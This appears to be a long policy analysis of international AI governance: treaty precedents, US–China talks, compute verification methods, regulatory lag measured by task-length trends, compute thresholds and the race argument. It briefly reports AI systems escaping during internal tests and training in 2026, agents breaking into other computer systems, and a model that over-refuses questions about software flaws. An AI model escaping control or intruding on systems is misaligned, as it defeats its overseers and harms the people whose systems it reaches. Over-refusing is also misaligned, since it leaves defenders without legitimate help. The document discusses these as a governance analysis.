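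These cases show that people do not develop every valuable technology as soon as they can. But none of them combined quick profits for developers with a likely military advantage, as AI does. Nuclear weapons are the closest military parallel, and governments prevented most of the feared spread of those weapons but did not stop the countries that already had them.

### What to expect if these features matter

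If nuclear controls succeeded because inputs were scarce and plants were easy to spot, governments should be able to limit who trains the largest AI models for a few years, though with a good deal of leakage. Chip controls have fit this expectation so far, but it will become less reliable as training gets cheaper and China builds its own supply chain.

Control should become much harder once someone publishes or steals the weights of a dangerous model. Governments would then have to rely on the methods they use against biological hazards, such as restricting the materials an attacker needs and improving defences. This is the safest prediction because it depends mainly on how easy it is to copy a file.

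The United States and China should also find it easier to keep frontier AI from other countries than to limit their own AI. Hatz describes an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were both vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting nuclear weapons. American and Chinese officials don't yet share a similar view of AI.

Even if governments limited the spread of advanced AI as well as they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, that might not be enough. Korzekwa points out that the danger from most technologies grows with the number of plants or devices, but a single AI system might threaten the whole world. Having nine nuclear states rather than 25 is much better, but the same limit on developers with such a system might add little safety if one of them is careless.

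The weakest prediction is that a disaster would bring governments together. It rests mainly on Hiroshima, but the first plan for international control failed within a year of being presented, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't open for signature until 23 years after the bombing. Korzekwa adds that people may draw an unexpected lesson from an accident. Chernobyl was a strong argument for safer reactors, but much of the public took it as a reason to abandon nuclear power. After an AI disaster, voters might demand strict limits, or a government might decide that it needs to get the most powerful system before anyone else does.

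## Could states agree to limit AI and verify the limits?

No treaty limits how powerful an AI model may become. The United States and China could agree on a limit if both came to prefer mutual restraint to a race, and if each could catch the other cheating in time to respond. With some preparation, inspectors could probably detect very large secret training runs. So far, the evidence that either government wants such a limit is much weaker.

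### What treaties usually achieve

Steven Hoffman, who studies global health law, led a ten-year review of research on whether treaties work. He recounts in an article for Democracy Without Borders that his team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team then pooled the 82 better studies statistically. The results, published in 2022, showed that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects. Only those on trade and finance consistently succeeded.

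In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers to build in enforcement mechanisms, because enforcement was the one design choice that seemed able to improve treaties on security, human rights and the environment, among others. The treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments considered normal, not through slow legal processes.

These results are averages across very different agreements, so they are a starting point for judging an AI treaty rather than a forecast. They also cover only treaties that someone has studied. Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* describes the review as covering 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly the number of treaties that exist, not the number reviewed.

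Trade treaties may do better because members can enforce them on one another. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions, and a member that breaks its promise faces a claim from the country it has harmed. Disarmament treaties, by contrast, need independent inspection because cheating by a single state matters to every state. An AI treaty would need inspection too, but as in trade, members could also enforce it themselves, by refusing to sell chips to a country that broke the rules.

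The **Montreal Protocol** of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them could profit from selling the replacements. By Earth.Org's count, the protocol phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Cheating was hard to hide for long. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

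The **Chemical Weapons Convention**, in force since 1997, relies on declarations and inspectors because air samples can't reveal a stockpile of nerve gas. It worked well on weapons that governments were willing to declare. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of them had been destroyed. But Syria joined in 2013, handed over its declared stock and then, according to the convention's own investigators, used sarin again in 2017. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none ever has.

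### What governments have agreed about AI

Governments have held four major AI summits. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, the companies made their promises on safety frameworks. In Paris in February 2025, the agenda shifted towards investment and public benefit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

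| Agreement | What governments accepted | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Shared statements on AI's risks and benefits | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds states that ratify it, once enough have done so |
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | A yearly report by 40 experts | Its findings bind nobody |
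| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | None apparent |
| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions | None apparent, and nothing in writing |

The Council of Europe convention is the only entry in the table designed to create legal obligations, and it doesn't address how powerful a model may be. It largely exempts national security, and it lets each government decide how to apply its principles to private companies. The UN panel resembles the scientific body that reports on climate change. It could help governments agree on the facts, but the United States voted against appointing its members.

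### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Chinese and American officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

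*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both texts include a promise that the two countries will exchange views, but neither sets a date for opening the incident channel or commits anyone to use it.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure during a test, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. But a hotline needs rules about what to report. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who would answer at each end. Chinese officials apparently saw the same gap. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a social media account linked to China's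 state broadcaster, reports that the negotiators ran short of time in September and left the specifics for November. The commentary called for them to define a major risk, then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report one.

Bessent also said publicly that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing models before release and to create a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

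Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The reported agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes the new agreement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and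 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

The leaders' meeting was separate from the follow-up dialogue between officials. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. By early December neither government seemed to have published a result or confirmed that the session took place. It may have been held without an announcement or postponed. Either way, the dialogue has no known result beyond the promises made in September.

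### When would each side choose restraint?

Suppose two countries are considering a two-year agreement not to train models above some size. The table gives invented monthly payoffs, with country A's first. Both countries do better if they both hold back than if they both race, but each does best if it races while the other holds back.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
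| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If neither state can see what the other is doing, each gains by racing, whatever the other does. Both then get 1 a month, although they could have had 3 if both had held back.

Suppose that A cheats, and B finds out after *d* months and starts racing too. A gets 5 a month until then and 1 a month for the rest of the two years, or 5*d* + (24 − *d*) in total. Keeping the agreement would have given it 72, so A gains from cheating only if it stays hidden for more than 12 months. If B detects it after six months, A gets 48 and would have done better to comply.

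Inspection may also expose secrets. If each country loses 1 point a month that way, keeping the agreement is worth only 48 points, and violations have to be detected within six months instead of twelve. If each loses 2 points a month, the agreement is no better than an open race. A treaty therefore needs inspections that work quickly and reveal little.

The calculation also assumes that B can catch up once it discovers what A has done. A large training run may take about three months. If the resulting model gave A a lasting military advantage, discovering the run in month six would be too late, and B would have to detect it within weeks, while it was still going.

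If A expects to win an open race and values that at 4 a month, it prefers racing even with perfect inspection, so better verification wouldn't produce an agreement. American policy looks closer to this case. Bessent said US laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead makes him freer to hold talks, but it also gives him less reason to accept a limit.

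Fear of the technology itself could change the payoffs. If racing alone earned only 2, because the winner might lose control of its own system, neither country would want to cheat while the other kept its word. Each would restrain itself as long as it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. Inspection would then serve mainly to reassure each country that the other was complying. Scientific evidence about the danger might therefore help a treaty as much as better inspection technology.

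### How inspectors could check

Verifiers would have to check whether a country has undeclared chips and whether it is using its declared chips for forbidden training. No single method is enough for both checks. The readiness ratings below are judgements.

| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Little alone, but they give inspectors something to check | Ready | How much compute a country has, and where |
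| Chip tracking | Declared chips that disappear or move | Registry ready; secure tracking at an early stage | Location and ownership of chips |
| Inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips | Ready for counting | Hardware and site design |
| Checks on computation | Forbidden training on declared chips | Mostly research | Anything from chip activity to model weights |
| Intelligence | Large undeclared sites | In use | Possibly how the other side gathers intelligence |
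| Whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false records | Depends on legal protection | Whatever the person knows |

The first step is **declarations**, in which each country would list its large data centres, the number and type of chips in them, and their main customers. Customers need to be listed because Chinese developers use many chips outside China. Before the US tightened its rules in November 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). A declaration covering only Chinese territory would miss the rented chips. Owners of smuggled chips would be unlikely to declare them without an amnesty.

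**Chip tracking** would make the declarations harder to falsify. Belfield suggests starting with a unique identity for each advanced chip and an international registry, then adding records of every transfer and random audits. The audits could be fairly small. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them, and inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the missing chips is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of discovering the fraud.

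Smugglers have already copied printed serial numbers onto other machines, so those numbers aren't enough to identify a chip. A secret key inside the chip would be harder to fake and could also help show where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with the key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes at most 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further.

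Nvidia had developed optional software for locating its chips by the end of 2025, but millions of older chips lack secure tracking hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, including tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China would be unlikely to trust a tracking system controlled by an American company, so both countries would probably have to examine the design.

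**Inspectors on site** would count the chips, check for tampering and compare their findings with the declarations. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it lets a host cover sensitive equipment as long as it can answer the inspectors' question in another way. An AI developer could cover its screens and still let inspectors count its servers. The layout and cabling might reveal something about its methods, but much less than the model itself would.

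**Checks on what a cluster computed** are the hardest part technically. In a simple version described by Belfield, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chips are in use but not what they are computing. Power use and traffic between servers could reveal a bit more, because in conventional training thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

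These signals have become harder to interpret because developers now improve models partly by having them produce and score huge numbers of answers, and this process can look like ordinary customer use. A developer could also disguise its traffic.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger test in 2023. During training, chips would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would keep a log of the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could later repeat a stretch of the run of their choice from the logged starting point and check whether the resulting weights matched the fingerprint the chip had recorded. A false log would probably fail this test, and inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the run.

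To repeat the work, inspectors would need the weights and training data, which no developer would hand to a rival. They might instead repeat it on computers that both sides had examined, in a sealed room at the developer's site, and take out only the result. Researchers have worked on the parts of such a system, but rival governments have never used it on a frontier model. Even an honest repetition may not match the original exactly, because of small differences in how chips round numbers.

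Intelligence agencies would search for sites that a country never declared. A cluster of 32,000 H100 chips uses around 45 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling. Satellites can spot the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites each used to check compliance with their first arms agreements, and an AI treaty could include the same promise. But finding a site doesn't show what it is for, so inspectors would need the right to visit.

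**Whistleblowers** can reveal violations that satellite images don't show, as a defector did with the Soviet biological weapons programme. A large secret training project would employ hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. American whistleblowers would have more protection than Chinese ones, which would make the agreement less balanced. A treaty could provide rewards and asylum, but many governments would see that as encouraging espionage.

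Used together, these methods would make a very large secret project difficult. They would be much weaker against a small one.

### Proposals for a treaty

Belfield's proposed international agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes. It would start with shared evaluations, then move on to common safeguards, compliance checks and trial audits of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the technology's benefits, giving countries another reason to join. At home, governments would first require notice of large training runs, then a safety assessment, and perhaps eventually government approval before a run could start.

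The threat of losing access to advanced chips is a strong incentive for a country that imports them and has no prospect of making its own. It is much weaker for China, which is already cut off from the best chips and is building a domestic industry, and for the United States, which is unlikely to cut off its own supply. The agency could therefore end up supervising every country except the two that matter most. Belfield's best reply is that the process is gradual, and the two powers could join later in exchange for inspecting each other. He accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades, which is a long time given how fast AI is developing.

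In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, drafted a much stricter treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The monitoring threshold is set this low so that the largest unmonitored cluster would need about five years to reach the training cap.

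A strict cap is harder to verify than a loose one. The next table shows what a cheater would need to reach each cap in 90 days, under the same H100 assumptions as before.

| Cap on one run | H100s needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁸ operations | 3.2 million | 4,500 MW |

A cluster of 320 chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building, while 3.2 million would need the output of several large power stations. The highest cap would therefore be the easiest to enforce, but it would also allow the most dangerous models. Any fixed cap would also protect less over time as training methods improved. To address these problems, the institute proposes moving nearly all advanced chips into monitored sites and restricting some research. That might work, but it would stop frontier development and ask companies to give up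 an industry in which they are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Governments would probably accept it only if they already believed that the alternative was catastrophe.

More modestly, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes in Caixin that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments could agree on a few tests, such as whether a system can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Each could enforce the tests on its own companies, so neither would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. Both could build on existing policy, since China already reviews public AI services before release and the US has a voluntary framework.

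This agreement wouldn't limit training, and neither side could be sure that the other's tests were honest. It would also have done little about the escapes of 2026, which happened during internal tests and training. But each country would gain from testing its own models even if the other cheated, so the agreement would depend far less on verification than a cap would. It also fits current politics better. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing first need a habit of talking. Agreeing on which test results are alarming would also help them decide when to use their hotline.

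## Can policy keep pace with AI, and can it backfire?

Governments might need decades to build the institutions for an AI treaty. Even ordinary laws take years to write and enforce, while developers release new frontier models every few months. Governments may lose their influence over the technology if they wait, but they may steer it the wrong way if they act before they understand it.

### Too early or too late

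In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described what became known as the **Collingridge dilemma**, as Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. A technology is easiest to control early, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". His remedies included keeping several options open and choosing technologies that people can correct when they turn out badly. He thought many small units left more options than a few huge ones that depend on expensive, specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI has instead come to rely on a few huge data centres, although these are also easier to inspect.

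With AI, governments face both halves of the dilemma at once. The industry is already entrenched, with hundreds of billions of dollars going into data centres every year. But each new model may have abilities that nobody has studied, so officials learn about the harms of one generation while companies are building the next.

Governments have nevertheless controlled many technologies reasonably well. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, separates knowledge of a risk from the capacity to control it, and finds that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Regulators let millions of polluting cars onto the road, but understood exhaust well enough to reduce it later. Nobody could calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but there were few operators and almost everyone accepted the need for strict, overlapping safeguards. The article places AI among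 the loosely defined technologies for which both knowledge and control are weak. Small advances can easily get around a rule with fixed boundaries, as they did when legislators tried to ban cloning.

Frontier AI developers are no more numerous than nuclear reactor operators, but people agree much less about how careful the developers need to be. Waiting for that agreement could be a mistake. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that early action on limited information might prevent a harm that later, better-informed action can't. This is a good reason to act early on harms that spread fast and can't be undone, but it doesn't help officials decide which warnings to believe.

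### How far the law falls behind

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the **pacing problem** as the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) attributes it partly to developers knowing more than officials and partly to lobbying by groups that benefit from the existing rules.

One way to measure the lag is by how much AI models improve before a policy takes effect. METR tracks the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs for them. EU negotiators reached their political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, about 32 months later. Over that period, task length would grow about 24-fold if it doubled every seven months, or 256-fold if it doubled every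 four.

| Policy | Lag | Growth in task length, doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force, from charter to deadline | 4 months | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| AI Diffusion Rule, from abandonment to replacement | 18 months | 23-fold | 6-fold |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, from deal to enforcement | 32 months | 256-fold | 24-fold |
| EU rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, from deal to start | 48 months | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

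These figures make the EU look slower than it was, because developers' duties began after 20 months and companies knew the text well before then. A general duty to assess and reduce risks also continues to apply as models improve, whereas numerical limits, lists and named tests go out of date much faster.

### What task length measures

METR gives AI agents more than 200 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need to complete a task. The **50% time horizon** is the human completion time at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually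 finish tasks several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025. In a January update, METR (2026) put it at 196 days over the whole period but only 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the EU's 32 months would contain nearly 11 doublings, an almost 2,000-fold increase. The lag calculation therefore depends heavily on which part of the trend one expects to continue.

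The trend in time horizons is still more reliable than any single model's estimated horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR's test also can no longer reliably measure the best models. METR (2026) reported in March that none of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The resulting report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of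 the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A task 256 times longer isn't 256 times harder for a model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in practice, and that the gap is widening.

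Task length is an even poorer guide to risk. An expert might need only an afternoon to find a flaw in a widely used program, yet do far more damage with it than with a month of ordinary programming. Reliability also matters less to some attackers than to businesses. METR (2026) notes that some work isn't worth automating unless the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. But an attacker who can make five independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The harm then depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well the targets defend themselves.

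### Limits that go out of date

Fixed compute thresholds become inaccurate in two ways. As companies build larger data centres, more models cross the threshold, including some that nobody considers dangerous. As training becomes more efficient, models with dangerous capabilities can fall below it. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year, as it has before, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold in California and New York, would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in a year and just over 10²⁵ in two years. Soon afterwards it would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

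More time to reason, new tools or many copies working together can also give a model new abilities after a regulator has classified it, without changing the compute used to train it.

METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 found rapid progress that a compute limit would have missed. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI models helping with research. Several of those models were unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would have missed them too.

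### Keeping rules current

**Delegated updating** lets an agency change a threshold without a new law. The European Commission can do this under the AI Act, while California's SB 53 only has a state department recommend changes to the legislature each year. Delegation is quicker, but the agency may drift from the legislature's intent or give in to lobbying, and in the United States a court may rule that it exceeded its authority. Delegation can also still be too slow. Nvidia redesigned its chips faster than the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its export limits.

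A **sunset clause** forces legislators to reconsider a law by making it expire unless they renew it. But a good law can also expire because the legislature is gridlocked. US security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023, even though the House had voted 409–1 to extend them.

Emergency powers are the fastest remedy. Lutnick's letter took Anthropic's Fable off the market in a day. But they skip the review that might catch a mistake, and temporary powers may also last a long time. After the main US export-control statute expired in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in place until Congress passed a replacement in 2018.

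**Capability triggers** impose duties when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, however much compute it used. They are closer to what governments worry about, but somebody has to decide when a model qualifies. For example, Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the difference.

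METR's estimate of 1.9 uses a slightly different baseline, and its 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well to either side of two. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company had already met it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed an earlier warning threshold.

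Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. A law whose duties begin at a capability threshold would therefore have to give regulators access to confidential data and specify what happens when the estimate is uncertain. For example, the duties could apply if the top of the estimated range is above the threshold.

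A government could combine these approaches by using compute to decide which developers' models must be tested, and the test results to decide what else those developers must do. This would still miss some dangerous models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers control over all AI development unrealistic and settles for "a modicum of order".

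### What survives a change of government

Even a rule that keeps up with the technology may not outlast the government that wrote it.

| Policy | Legal form | After the next government took office |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Presidential order | Ended on the first day |
| US agencies' AI inventories | Statute | Continued |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule, not yet in effect | Dropped |
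| Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Agency rules in effect | Continued, but with licences for better chips |
| US testing centre | Government body without its own statute | Continued under a new name, with unstable leadership |
| British testing institute | Government body without its own statute | Continued, with more money |

Legal form explains part of this pattern. A president can revoke an executive order in minutes, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. Britain's institute had no statute protecting it, yet it survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government, probably because both parties wanted it. Statutes are also vulnerable without political support. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI and Colorado replaced its AI law before either had taken full effect.

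A policy can weaken long before it is reversed if people expect the reversal. Universities spent a year preparing for a 2024 policy on dangerous biological research, and Trump cancelled it at the last moment. Next time, they may wait until after the election to prepare. AI developers have the same reason to delay spending on compliance with a rule that the next president has promised to cancel.

But Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable also applies to policies, and a bad AI rule that nobody can remove could do more harm than a good one that lapses. Legislators could put the testing body, its funding and its right to information into statute, and leave thresholds and test methods to rules that officials can change more easily. The House bill on the US testing centre would do some of this.

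### When steering goes the wrong way

Regulation can **entrench large companies**. A compliance programme that costs $10 million a year would take 10% of a company's revenue if it earns $100 million a year, but 0.05% if it earns $20 billion. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained market share, although the overall effect faded within the year. Revenue thresholds like California's reduce this problem for AI.

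Rules can also push work abroad. US chip controls, for example, led Chinese developers to rent chips in Southeast Asia. Companies' threats to leave are less reliable evidence of this. Reuters reported in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but the company stayed and later signed the Code of Practice.

Secrecy may be a bigger problem than relocation. If duties begin when a model is released to the public, a developer can avoid them by keeping its best model for internal use. Developers already have commercial reasons to do this, since an unreleased model can speed up their research without helping competitors. It would therefore be hard to tell how much a release rule had added to the secrecy. A regulator could reduce the incentive by applying the duties to internal use as well.

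A policy can speed up the race it was meant to slow. Chip controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Deadlines can have a similar effect on companies. The EU gave developers two more years to comply for models already on the market by 2 August 2025, which gave them a reason to release before that date. There is no clear evidence that any developer rushed a launch because of this.

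Finally, governments can **focus on the wrong danger**. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that Chernobyl will eventually have killed about 4,000 people, while pollution from coal power killed 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. If fear of reactors kept coal plants running, precautions against a rare disaster led to deaths from everyday pollution. AI safeguards can involve the same trade-off. A model that refuses most questions about software flaws hinders some attackers, but also the people trying to fix those flaws.

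### Does regulation forfeit the race?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He rejects three assumptions behind it: that a lead in AI lasts, that regulation slows developers considerably, and that the speed gained by deregulating makes a country safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty for companies, and a country that races without safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems it can't control.

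Vice President JD Vance argued the opposite in Paris in 2025, warning that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Leopold Aschenbrenner made a stronger version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, arguing that a democracy with a comfortable lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment to make its systems safe, whereas neither side could risk a pause in a close race. If the less careful country wins, the other's precautions won't have protected anyone.

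Abiri takes the short lead he describes to mean that moving faster gains little, but a country only months ahead could also lose its position through a short delay. AI-assisted research makes this objection more serious. If a leader now makes two years of progress in one, a seven-month lead equals about 14 months of progress at the old rate.

Abiri makes a stronger point in asking how much regulation slows developers. Suppose China trails by seven months and keeps up its current pace. If rules slow American developers by 5%, China gains 0.6 months a year and needs almost 12 years to catch up. If rules halve the American pace, China catches up in 14 months. Nobody has measured the figure for frontier AI, and the research on innovation that Abiri cites mostly concerns environmental rules. But the laws passed so far mainly require documents and tests, so they probably slow developers by much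 closer to 5% than 50%.

The race argument is therefore a strong objection to a long unilateral halt to training but a weak one to most existing rules. It even supports some regulation, such as a law requiring developers to secure their model weights, which would improve safety and help prevent a developer from losing its lead overnight. Aschenbrenner himself wanted much tighter security.

### What a crisis makes possible

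The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes happen in **policy windows**, when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood come together. A crisis can get a problem recognised and sometimes create the favourable mood, but somebody must already have prepared the proposal. The chip rule of November 2026 fits this description, since officials probably had a draft ready when the Nvidia scandal broke.

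The AI incidents of 2026 opened a window of this kind. In September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) backed him, while Huang and Trump disagreed. Still, the months after the incidents brought the White House accord, the Super Intelligence Force, the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and more money for Britain's testing institute.

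Governments did all of this without passing a new law. Five months after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress still hadn't passed a statute on frontier AI. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, Congress took until June 2002 to strengthen the rules on dangerous pathogens, so this delay isn't unusually long. But those letters killed five people, while the AI incidents mostly harmed companies, and the president in 2026 opposed strict regulation. The incidents made it easier for officials to ask developers for promises and information, but did much less to give officials new powers over developers that refuse.

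A crisis can also narrow a government's attention. The companies' first deadlines under the accord concern models that get into other computer systems, which is sensible after the summer's attacks but does little about biological weapons. Some crises lead governments to speed up technological development. The United States responded to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 by spending far more on science and rockets. A surprise Chinese breakthrough in AI could have the same effect, even if American developers had recently apologised for problems with their own models.
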